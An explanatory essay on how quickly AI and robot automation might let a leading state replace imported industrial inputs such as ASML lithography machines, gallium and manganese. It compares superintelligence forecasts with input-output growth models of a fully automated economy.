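# How fast AI-driven automation could let a leading state replace foreign industrial inputs

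## What it takes to replace a foreign input, and why the time matters

A foreign input is a good, machine, material or service that a country's industry needs and buys from abroad. For example, American companies such as Nvidia design the AI chips in US data centres, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan, and it prints their finest patterns with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. The United States and China have the most capable AI systems, and both rely on such imports to run them and build more. Some forecasters think AI research and robot labour could let whichever state leads in AI (the leader) make these inputs at home within months or a few years. Others think it would take decades because of the factories, know-how, minerals and permits required, or that it would not be worth attempting.

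A fab is a factory that makes chips. It builds layers of circuitry on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. A modern chip can have as many as 100 layers, each lined up with the layers below to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The process takes hundreds of steps and up to four months, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. The air in most fabs holds at most ten particles of 100 to 200 nanometres per cubic metre, compared with about 10,000 dust particles per cubic metre in a clean modern hospital.

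The lithography machine, which ASML describes as essentially a projector, prints the pattern. It shines light through a mask, a blueprint four times larger than the intended pattern, and its optics shrink the image onto a light-sensitive wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints another copy, repeating this until the wafer is covered. A complete chip takes 100 or more such passes over the wafer. Fabs print the coarser layers with deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and the finest with extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which has a wavelength of just 13.5 nanometres. EUV took more than two decades to develop, and ASML alone spent more than €6 billion on the research over 17 years.

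The United States now spends about $840 billion a year, some 2.5% of its GDP, on data centres and the computing and communications equipment inside them. Most of this investment goes to imports, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* by the economist Furman (2026). To simulate the boom's effect on the economy, Furman assumed that imports make up 75% of the extra spending, with shares of close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and only about 10% for construction. These assumptions are probably not too high, since Furman adds that the trade data suggest the overall share could be even higher. AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to an estimate by Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Computer hardware was roughly half of that. The rest included electrical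 equipment, networking gear and cooling systems, so a country that made all its own chips would still have much left to replace.

### The layers of dependence

Building a chip fab at home shifts a state's dependence from foreign chips to the foreign inputs needed to make them. The fab needs machines, the machines need parts, and the parts need refined materials, which come from mined ore. Every stage also needs people who know how to do the work.

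The American effort to bring production of finished chips home is well under way, but output is still modest. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab near Phoenix, Arizona, on 4 December 2026, and Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, reports plans for twelve plants on the site. *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), an account of New York Times reporting by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, cites figures from the industry analyst Handel Jones of about 30,000 wafers a month in Arizona, against 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan. Jones puts Arizona at 10 to 12% of TSMC's worldwide supply, and its chips are about two generations behind the best that TSMC makes at home. Part of that lag is deliberate, because Taiwanese rules require the company's foreign fabs to stay at least one generation behind. Older chips are also a weak point. Kreps (2026),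 in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, describes the pandemic shortages of simple control chips for cars, industrial machinery and defence systems. China's main gap in finished goods, like America's, is at Nvidia and TSMC, and the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* describes a large state investment fund that Beijing set up to depend less on such companies.

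The United States and China need the same machine to make advanced chips, an EUV system that costs roughly $380 million and comes only from ASML. American fabs can buy one, but export controls bar Chinese fabs from doing so. According to the World Economic Forum essay, China has no domestic alternative and will not have one for years, despite a long state programme to build one. The essay also describes two German firms that supply parts for the machine as irreplaceable: Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. Even with a perfect copy of ASML's blueprints, an American company would still have to order its mirrors from Germany, while a Chinese company, without access to either supplier, would have to make both the mirrors and the laser itself.

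Refined materials are a different kind of problem, because the quantities and sums can be tiny. For the United States, one example is gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips. Schnebele (2026) reports in *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey data sheet, that the country has produced no primary gallium since 1987 and that China makes 99% of the world's supply. The United States imported about $15 million worth of the metal in 2025, which is very little beside $840 billion of data-centre spending. An input's price is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to do without. China, for its part, needs hyperpure silicon to make wafers, and the World Economic Forum essay places critical capacity for that material in the United States, Germany and Japan.

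Steelmaking needs manganese, which has no satisfactory substitute in its major uses (Kim, *Manganese*, 2026). American mines have produced no ore with 20% or more manganese since 1970. The remaining American deposits are very low grade, and 64% of the imported ore comes from Gabon. China is hardly better placed, since it makes about half of the world's steel but mined only 700,000 of the 20 million tonnes of manganese produced in 2025, or 3.5%. *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold* lists manganese among 16 minerals for which the United States relied wholly on imports that year. China is a major supplier of 14 of the 33 critical minerals for which the United States relies most heavily on imports, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026).

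Skilled labor is the hardest layer to quantify. A TSMC executive named a shortage of construction workers in Arizona as a problem still to solve, according to TechNews' *台積電加碼投資美國，看好 AI 晶片強勁需求持續數年* (2026), which relays Reuters. Inside the fabs, *Rebuilding the American edge* (Cheng, 2026) says it is difficult to restore technical expertise that the United States lost long ago. The World Economic Forum essay puts Chinese spending at $150 billion, part of it meant to replicate the Dutch lithography machines, yet finds Chinese firms still several generations behind. It attributes the gap to accumulated learning that money cannot buy. That may be right, but slow progress could have other causes, and whether AI could supply the missing skill is one of the main points on which forecasters disagree.

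### Three goals, and one definition

"Replacing" an input can mean at least three things: making one working copy, making enough for essential needs, or making the full volume at a cost that competes with the foreign supplier's. Gallium illustrates the difference. The US government has granted $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that is meant to recover the metal from industrial waste. If the plant works, the country will have its working copy. Meeting essential needs would take more, for instance a steady supply for the defence electronics in which, according to Schnebele, gallium compounds have no effective substitute. Full volume would be only about 19,000 kilograms a year, some 2% of world output, but it would be hard to produce at a competitive cost. China makes about 900,000 kilograms a year and has the capacity to make 1.6 million, so its producers could flood the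 market and undercut any newcomer.

Replacement time here means the time from the decision to replace a foreign input until domestic supply meets essential needs. A single prototype isn't enough, because a foreign supplier could still hurt the country by cutting it off. Domestic supply doesn't have to match foreign prices, though. Companies care about competitive cost in ordinary times, but a government that fears a cut-off can pay more.

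The word "essential" in the definition is ambiguous. It could cover only the chips in a government's weapons, or enough chips to keep its lead in AI growing, which might be a hundred times as many. The choice affects how we judge TSMC's Arizona project. TSMC announced the project in 2020, and in July 2026 Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, found the first fab profitable but still increasing its output. A tenth of TSMC's supply might well cover the military. But the Arizona chips still go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the separate pieces of silicon into a usable processor, so on a strict reading the site does not yet meet even the military's needs.

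### When the clock starts

Forecasters also measure the time to replace an input from different starting points. Some count from today, with today's workers and permits. Others count from full automation, when AI and robots can do all the mental and physical work that production needs. Still others count from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts at nearly all mental work. Superintelligence could arrive well before there are enough robots to carry out its designs.

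The World Economic Forum essay measures replacement time from today. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is about what happens after AI has automated both mental and physical labour. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the essay as speculative and acknowledges that no country is self-sufficient. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could make more chips. Forethought suggests that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, but that an economy doubling every year, or even every week, would soon make up the loss. The two essays seem to disagree, but both could be right because they have different starting points.

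Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one forecaster says replacing ASML would take twelve years from today, and another says it would take two years from full automation, which the second forecaster expects in ten years. Both forecasts give the same date, although the second sounds six times as optimistic. A later start also changes what the leader has to replace, because ten more years of ordinary industrial policy would have given it more fabs at home and more people trained to run them, while foreign suppliers would have advanced their technology too. A replacement time therefore means little unless one knows the starting point and which of the three goals the forecaster had in mind.

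### An invented example

Suppose a country wants to replace a foreign machine. Research takes 2 years, building the capacity to produce the machine takes 2, installing the machines in fabs takes 1, and raising the yield (the share of chips from a production line that work) takes 1 more. No step can start before the previous one ends, so the total is 6 years. Now let AI do the research ten times faster:

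2 ÷ 10 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.2 years

A tenfold speed-up in research cuts the total by 30%. Even infinitely fast research would leave 4 years for the other steps. If AI and robots sped up every step tenfold, the total would be about seven months. So two people who agree on how good AI will be at research can still differ by years about the total, because they disagree about how much it will speed up building the plant, installing the equipment and raising the yield.

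A project's critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets its shortest possible duration. This path can run through a single component. If the machine in the example also needs a mirror that takes 5 years to develop and produce, in parallel with the 4 years of research and building for the rest of the machine, installation has to wait for the mirror, and the total is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 years. Faster research on the rest of the machine would then save no time. The layers matter because the slowest necessary part, at any depth, holds up everything above it. Real projects can finish sooner by overlapping steps, such as starting on the factory before the design is final, but they then risk building the wrong factory.

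### Why suppliers care about the date

A supplier's threat to cut off trade restrains the leader only while the remaining replacement time is longer than the leader's stocks would last. In the 4.2-year case above, a leader with a year's reserve of spare machines and parts could withstand a cutoff from 3.2 years after the decision, because the reserve would last until the replacement was ready. Both sides can estimate this date, at least roughly, since a fab under construction is hard to hide. The supplier therefore has a reason to use the threat early or trade it for a lasting benefit, while the leader has a reason to keep buying and stay on good terms until the date has passed. Forethought adds that a country able to endure a break in trade gets better terms without having to make the break, and might prefer to withdraw from trade gradually. The bargaining can therefore shift years before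 the domestic factory opens.

Stocks of some inputs would last much longer than others. According to the US Geological Survey, American users in 2025 held 3,400 kilograms of gallium, about nine weeks' worth at that year's consumption of 19,000 kilograms, and roughly six months' worth of manganese ore. Rationing would make both last longer, and government reserves could add to them. A cut-off of machines stops growth well before it stops production, because a fab that cannot buy more lithography systems can keep running the ones it has for as long as it can service them.

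China has been using its position in gallium this way. It banned exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs only to 27 January 2027, while a separate ban on sales to American military users stays in force. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports a similar two-month extension for another group of metals, and because both extensions are so short, the threat of renewed controls remains.

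The strength of the threat is open to dispute. Kumar (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, finds that the United States coped well, partly by buying gallium from Japan, Germany and Canada. But Germany stopped primary production in 2016, and Japan makes about 3,000 kilograms a year. Much of the gallium those countries sell must have originally come from China or from recycled scrap. The United States had changed suppliers, which it could do quickly, but it still had no primary source of its own.

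## The view that superintelligent AI could do it in months

The fastest forecasts count from the arrival of superintelligence and assume that only one company or country has it for at least a few months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defended this view in 2025 while debating Tom Davidson in the comments on Davidson's Forethought essay about outgrowing the rest of the world. Kokotajlo argued that even a small nation could outgrow all the others combined if it reached superintelligence years before them, and perhaps even months before, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. He thought even an embargo might fail, depending on how much manufacturing and raw material it takes to start a robot economy.

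### From data centre to factory

Kokotajlo supposes that AI makes technology advance 100 times faster than normal, so that a six-month lead equals about 50 years of ordinary progress. AIs could then design new processes instead of copying what foreign firms do now. Meanwhile, the AI company would earn money from software, drugs, films and consulting, and use it to buy materials and hire people to build the first robots and factories. Those would build better robots and factories, with each generation taking less time than the one before. Eventually the company would produce so much itself that its cash would be "basically worthless".

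*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025, gives dates for this build-up. By mid-2028 the leading American AI is far beyond the best humans in every field. The United States and China set up special economic zones where they waive red tape, investors put in trillions of dollars, and the AI instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, and a year later the zones are overcrowded. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues themselves gave median dates for human-level AI ranging from 2028 to 2035, somewhat later than in the scenario, so the intervals between events matter more than the exact dates.

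The zones are far from self-sufficient at first. The authors estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it were self-sufficient, and trade with the ordinary economy makes it grow faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect trade to help most early on, when the robot makers depend on outside shipments. This route to independence therefore begins with heavy imports, and an embargo would do the most damage in those first months.

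The scenario relies on converting existing factories. New ones take six to nine months to build in China at best, and more than two years in most Western countries, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up* puts world car production at about 90 million a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. If half of that mass went into 80-kilogram robots instead, the same plants could make about 840 million robots a year. The *AI 2027* figure of a million robots a month is 1.4% of that, so it is not unreasonable, at least by weight.

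The speed of the conversion is much less certain. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, cites an American precedent. In the 1940s the government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later the factory was producing a bomber an hour. The argument is that if officials then could move industry to a war footing in three years, superintelligence could do it in one. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a larger speed-up, of about five times. Alexander says he is sceptical of this part, though only because of "vague heuristics".

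The wartime record can be read in different ways. In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up*, Kokotajlo estimated that output of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in one to two years, then slowed to roughly a doubling each year. Epoch AI found that wartime shocks sped up growth already under way by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Human managers ran all of those efforts, so AI might do better, but a fivefold improvement on a wartime mobilisation would be unprecedented.

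### The ASML test

Both men treated ASML as one of the hardest cases for the fast view. Davidson raised it as an objection. He argued that an AI company could build up industry fastest by using the knowledge, skills and machines of existing firms, but that those firms might demand a large share of the gains. ASML has a monopoly, so it could refuse, wait six months and deal with the runner-up in AI instead. If the leader tried to manage without ASML, the runner-up could work with it and recover some of the lost ground.

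Kokotajlo replied that superintelligent AIs "can probably find a workaround if ASML is obstinate". The AI company might buy ASML outright or steal the data. Or it could offer ASML's suppliers "giant gobs of money" to supply it instead, then build its own machines in less than six months. He expected robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing to be easier, because they have more sellers, who would struggle to hold out together.

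Davidson doubted that theft would work, because companies like ASML keep their secrets in people's heads and on machines with no internet connection. He also doubted the six-month timeline. ASML built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, and a newcomer can't get as much by outbidding ASML for a few months of parts. If, for example, ASML's plant took ten years of supplier output to build, a newcomer who bought everything the suppliers made for six months would have a twentieth of that, and would have to use it twenty times as efficiently to match ASML's capacity.

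A leader could meet its essential needs without matching ASML's full capacity, though. And Davidson himself estimated "many months of delay", even for a company that did not know ASML's trade secrets. The disagreement is surprisingly small, since once both men had assumed superintelligence, the sceptic's estimate was also in months.

More importantly, neither of Kokotajlo's routes would make the leader independent. If an American company bought ASML, the factories would still be in the Netherlands, and the Dutch government could block the export of the machines. If the company paid ASML's suppliers instead, it would still be buying Zeiss's mirrors and Trumpf's lasers from Germany. Making those at home would take more time, which the six-month estimate doesn't include.

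ASML's bargaining power also depends on whether a runner-up is worth waiting for. If the leader could hold back every rival for years, ASML would gain nothing by waiting. Davidson called this Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

Kokotajlo put the chance that AIs could carry out a more radical plan in under three months at more than 5% but less than 50%. In this plan, the AIs first make themselves far more capable and then design and build nanobots, microscopic machines that could assemble other products. He gave no probability for the six months, and called the slower timeline in *AI 2027* his "extremely unconfident best guess". Davidson agreed that the nanobot plan had a more than 5% chance. He would still bet against a single AI company outgrowing the rest of the world, though he found it more plausible than when he wrote the essay.

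That bet concerns something much harder than replacing ASML. In the fast case Davidson finds most plausible, a company has a six-month lead and $250 billion of physical capital, which doubles every month. After six doublings it would have $16 trillion, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. It would fall far short of outgrowing the rest of the world unless the doublings sped up, as Davidson thinks they might. But $16 trillion of factories and machines would be more than enough for a lithography industry, if they were the right machines. So one could agree with Davidson about the world economy and still expect ASML's monopoly to end quickly.

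### A new technology instead of a copy

Davidson thought that leapfrogging ASML would be much less efficient than working with it. But elsewhere in the exchange he argued that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing, because the copier starts with clues such as the physical product. He was explaining how other countries might catch up with the leader, but the same reasoning applies to a leader trying to catch up with ASML, because American fabs already own EUV machines that an AI could study in detail.

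Copying an EUV machine exactly is still a huge job. Each machine has over 100,000 parts, according to Fortune (2024), and whoever copies it has to make, buy or find a substitute for every one. A new design could avoid the parts that are hardest to get, perhaps including the German mirrors. But nobody has run such a design in a factory, and any new way of printing chips has to work with the hundreds of other steps in a fab or replace those too.

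Kokotajlo's nanobot plan is the most extreme version of this idea, because machines that assemble products from very small parts might need neither ASML nor most of today's industry. He imagines AIs working out the theory first, then running only the experiments needed to narrow down the designs, in parallel at perhaps thousands of laboratories. Adding laboratories would not speed up a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last, and it is unknown how much of the work is like that.

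### Growth in days or weeks

The most extreme claim is that the whole industrial base might, at a later stage, double in weeks or even days. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the build-up into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robot factories replace them, and finally nanotechnology takes over. Smaller things are faster to build, and Forethought uses living things to estimate how fast they could multiply. Some bacteria double in hours but may be too simple to rebuild an economy, so it looks to animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. *AI 2027* includes a bolder possibility, an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

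Even if such speeds are possible, they might come too late to matter for the first replacements. Forethought expects robots to double in about a year at first, and to double between one and five times before their growth rate itself doubles. Take the middle figure of three. The robots would double three times at 12 months each, three times at 6 months, three times at 3 months, and so on. Reaching a doubling time of under a week would take

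3 × (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375) ≈ 71 months,

or about six years. With Forethought's most favourable figure it would take two years, and with the least favourable almost ten. Doubling in weeks could therefore help a leader replace foreign inputs within months only if AI skipped most of this sequence, for instance by inventing nanotechnology before it had built much industry. Forethought allows for that possibility, and Kokotajlo's three-month plan depends on it.

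### The missing engineering

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, criticises arguments of this kind in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). Epoch finds it quite plausible that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research. But the forecasters it criticises then assume that enough brilliant AI workers could build almost anything within a few years. Ajeya Cotra, for example, expects a fast-evolving AI civilisation to develop technology like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch objects that the time must depend on how hard the particular technology is to build, which almost nobody has tried to work out. It accepts that fruit flies prove physical things can double quickly, but considers them weak evidence about AI.

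Epoch proposes choosing a specific technology, stating what the AIs can do, and estimating how long they would need. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build something in a few years, smarter ones could too, so the estimate would give an upper limit on the time even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would come up with. A similar estimate for an EUV machine would do more to settle the argument between Kokotajlo and Davidson than analogies with insects.

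Epoch knew of only one public example, a study of solar power by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* describes his design for the lightest solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour might build. The panel is a thin plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, which robots unroll and staple to the ground. It has to last only one year instead of 25, because in an economy growing this fast a panel only needs to last longer than it takes to replace itself. Iron-air batteries, made mainly from ordinary iron ore, store power for the night.

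With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system produces as much energy as went into making it in 10.4 days, compared with about a year for today's panels. The factories that make it also take energy to build, and faster growth leaves less time to spread that cost over their output. In Binder's estimate this adds 154 times the daily growth rate, g, to the payback time in days. The fastest possible growth then satisfies

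10.4g + 154g² = 1,

which gives growth of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises that to 16 days. Across the four designs that Binder considered, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with a delay of twelve days at every link in the supply chain.

This is the best support so far for doubling in weeks, and much stronger than an analogy. It also shows how redesign can work around a difficult input, since most of the savings come from using less material and accepting a short lifespan. But Binder rules out the artificial algae because nothing like them could generate electricity or move energy over long distances. Nanotechnology that must store and transmit power would also take weeks to double.

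The calculation shows how fast a working system could multiply but leaves out the time needed to develop the first one. Binder allows for decades of engineering advances. At 100 times the normal speed, thirty years of engineering would take less than four months. Some tests, however, are hard to speed up. The battery needs a catalyst that lasts a year, and researchers have shown one working for only hundreds of hours. Accelerated ageing tests might shorten the wait, but they could miss a fault that appears only with time.

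Solar power is also much simpler than chipmaking. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and silicon chips could hold back growth more than energy does, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, and finds them harder to estimate from first principles. There is a hint of this even in the solar design, which needs simple silicon switches to convert its power. The plant that makes the switches has to run for 151 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it, compared with 16 days for an aluminium smelting cell.

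## The view that full automation would allow it in several years

A more cautious forecast assumes only full automation with today's machines and methods, without superintelligence or new inventions. Growth then depends on how fast factories and machines can make more of themselves. Damon Binder estimates this from government statistics in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series that includes the solar design with the 16-day doubling time. He finds that a fully automated American economy could double about once a year, after a transition of several years. Trammell and Korinek, economists at Stanford and the University of Virginia, similarly find in general terms that machines able to make more machines would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not.

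If this is right, a leading state could have several times its present industrial capacity within a decade of full automation. Binder doesn't conclude that it could also make its own lithography machines by then, and his model supports that conclusion less than one might expect.

### How fast an economy can copy itself

An input-output table records what each industry in a country buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder uses the American tables for 2017, which divide the economy into 398 industries, and adds two more to supply robots and computing.

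For each industry, the model uses three figures per dollar of yearly output: what the industry uses up, how much equipment and building space it requires, and how much of that equipment and space wears out in a year. An example with invented numbers and only two industries, steel and machines, shows how these combine. Making $1 of machines uses up 50 cents of steel. Producing $1 of steel a year requires $2 of installed machines, and producing $1 of machines a year requires $1 of them. All machines lose a tenth of their value each year.

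To make $100 of machines a year, this economy needs $50 of steel a year. It therefore has $100 of machines in its steelworks and another $100 in its machine factories. Replacing worn machines takes $20 of the year's output, and the other $80 enlarges the stock of $200. The economy grows at

(100 − 20) ÷ 200 = 0.40 a year.

At a continuously compounded growth rate of 40% a year, the economy doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.40, or about 1.7 years. This rate is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. The economy can sustain it only while it produces twice as much machinery as steel, by dollar value. With any other mix, some of the capacity in one industry sits idle.

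With 400 industries the same sum becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x is the list of every industry's output and g is the growth rate. A holds the goods that each industry uses up, D the replacements for wear, and B the capital each industry needs. A computer finds the mix of industries and the growth rate at which output exactly covers these three uses. There is no term for goods that people consume, and none for trade.

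### What slows it down

Binder calculates that if labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the American economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year. Staffing factories around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, would raise the rate to 0.85 and still leave time for maintenance, changing tools and letting equipment cool. He also calculates a theoretical maximum, with every plant running all 168 hours of the week, and thinks a robot economy's growth rate would fall between that maximum and 0.85. He then adds costs one at a time.

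| Costs included so far | Growth per year, present hours | Round-the-clock staffing | All 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With round-the-clock staffing, the doubling time rises from ten months with free labour to 1.2 years once delays are included. Robots make little difference. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. Working almost nonstop, it does about $260,000 of work a year, valued at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks.

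The amount of computing needed to replace a worker is less certain. Binder relies on Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a million billion operations a second would match a human brain, which would let one server with eight AI chips replace about 130 workers. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from 0.88 years to 1.5. Binder writes in the August essay that a tenfold rise would not significantly affect growth, but a doubling time 70% longer seems significant.

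Mining gets more expensive as the best deposits run out. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's equipment would require mining roughly that much again, from poorer ore. Binder estimates that this would raise the capital needed per tonne by a factor of 1.4, and that growing the economy tenfold would raise it by a factor of 3.3. But scarcer metals together lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is such a small part of the economy.

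Oil is a bigger problem. The world has extracted 1,572 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. Growing it fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion, more than the remaining supply. Natural gas would last longer and coal longer still, but Binder considers burning coal on that scale catastrophic for the climate.

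A fully electrified economy grows more slowly because it needs more equipment to supply the same energy. At the costs projected for 2030, the growth rate is 0.45 with a grid of solar panels and four-hour batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power, compared with 0.79 with today's fuels. A reader commented on Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

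These electrified rates also leave out construction delays. If delays reduced them by the same proportion as in the table, growth would be about 0.38 to 0.42, and the economy would double every 1.6 to 1.8 years, so the 1.2-year figure is somewhat optimistic. Binder intends that figure's allowance for costlier fuel to cover a switch to renewables, but his estimates for a full switch are well below the 0.70 in the table.

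Delays slow growth because materials put into a factory produce nothing until it opens, and by then the rest of the economy has grown. In the two-industry example, a six-month wait for every new machine would cut the growth rate from 0.40 to 0.34. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders buy materials gradually, the average wait is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a building that takes a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Much longer delays would slow growth but not stop it. An average wait of two years for buildings and six months for equipment would still give a growth rate of 0.46, before accounting for higher mining costs.

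The last row of the table depends on politics as much as on production. By the August essay's estimate, the economy would double every 20 months if people consumed half of all output. Binder expects competition to keep consumption down. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year, one that reinvested all its output would produce about twice as much after two years as one that reinvested half.

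The results do not depend much on using American data. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser tables and gets 0.54 for the United States, 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France. He sets aside higher figures for Britain and Ireland because their data are distorted. He found no reliable data for China, so an estimate with China as the leader would be only an informed guess, but he expects it could grow somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour and less equipment.

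### Getting there from today's economy

Today's American economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of output to about 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long this change would take, starting with a formula simple enough to derive here.

Let Y be the yearly output of the existing economy, which stays constant, and let s be the share of it that investors put into a new, fully automated sector. That sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at rate g on top of what comes in from outside:

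dK/dt = gK + sY.

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (sY ÷ g)(e^(gt) − 1).

Suppose it takes k dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year. The new sector then matches the old economy, and total output has doubled, when K reaches kY. Solving for the time gives

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s).

About 13% of American GDP goes into buildings, equipment and housing, which Binder takes as a rough upper limit for s. With g = 0.6 and k = 3, roughly the American ratio,

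T = (1 ÷ 0.6) × ln(1 + 0.6 × 3 ÷ 0.13) ≈ 4.5 years.

If investors put in only 0.1% of GDP, the process takes 12.5 years. Binder's own rounded figures are about five years for the larger investment and about twelve for the smaller one. Investing 130 times less adds only eight years because the sector soon produces far more for itself than it receives. A lower growth rate adds more time when the initial investment is small. At g = 0.4, which is closer to the electrified case, the process takes 5.8 years with the larger investment and 17.7 with the smaller one.

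The formula treats all capital as interchangeable, so a dollar of capital could be part of a crane or an EUV machine. Binder's fuller model divides the economy into 71 industries. A planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add new capacity, while households keep consuming what they do today. Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mostly electricity, because everything needs energy and adding power stations is slow.

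With round-the-clock staffing and no construction delays, electricity output doubles in 2.4 years. The second doubling takes another 1.4 years and the third another 1.1, by which time the economy has nearly the right mix of industries. With realistic delays and saving, the first doubling takes about four to five years. For example, if the country invests at most half its output and new capacity takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. If it invests 30% and new capacity takes a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years and the two together take more than ten.

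Individual industries can grow much faster. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small that the rest of the economy can easily supply what they need to expand. The robot population passes 20 million in about the fourth year, which Binder finds broadly in line with Epoch AI's separate estimate based on robot supply chains.

Converting existing factories helps less than the wartime comparisons in *AI 2027* might suggest. Binder lets his planner tear down existing buildings and equipment and reuse the pieces, and finds that this brings forward the doubling of electricity by a few months at most, even with implausibly little waste. Most of what the country owns is either still in use or is housing, which doesn't help build factories. The country might still convert car plants quickly to make robots, but Binder's result suggests that the robots would then have to wait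 for electricity and other basic supplies.

All these times start at full automation and assume that it arrives in today's economy. Progress might be slow at first while investors change course and builders learn to use robots. But industry may already have shifted substantially towards automation by the time full automation arrives. Binder does not try to estimate either effect.

### Faster methods, and a boost before the robots

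Companies today buy durable, labour-saving equipment because workers are expensive and loans are cheap. Neither reason would hold once robots were cheap and capital could double in a year. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how much faster growth would be if companies chose existing methods to suit the new conditions. For instance, they could do without offices and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. They could even return to older methods. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers might be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five if it needed less machinery per ton.

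Binder concludes that such changes could raise growth to between 1 and 2 a year, doubling output every four to eight months. Some of this is fairly solid, particularly the savings on offices. The estimates of how flimsy each type of equipment could be are much weaker, because the AI model Claude supplied them from engineering judgement rather than measurements. The old methods also have limits. Only 97 of the 398 industries make anything that Binder could compare with an earlier period, and robots and computing must still come from the 2017 economy because nobody could make them in 1947.

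Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar doubling time a year earlier, in Forethought's essay on the industrial explosion. Their first estimate used American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about half as much value as its buildings and equipment were worth. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which they thought better management by AI could shorten to a year or less. Their second estimate started with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it would repay its cost in five months. They raised the estimate to a year or two because someone would also have to build the robot factories quickly and from scratch, then lowered it to about one year to account for cheap AI planning and design.

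Davidson and Hadshar's agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts. Davidson and Hadshar also give different estimates for the first doubling, about a year in one place and "on the order of a few years" in another.

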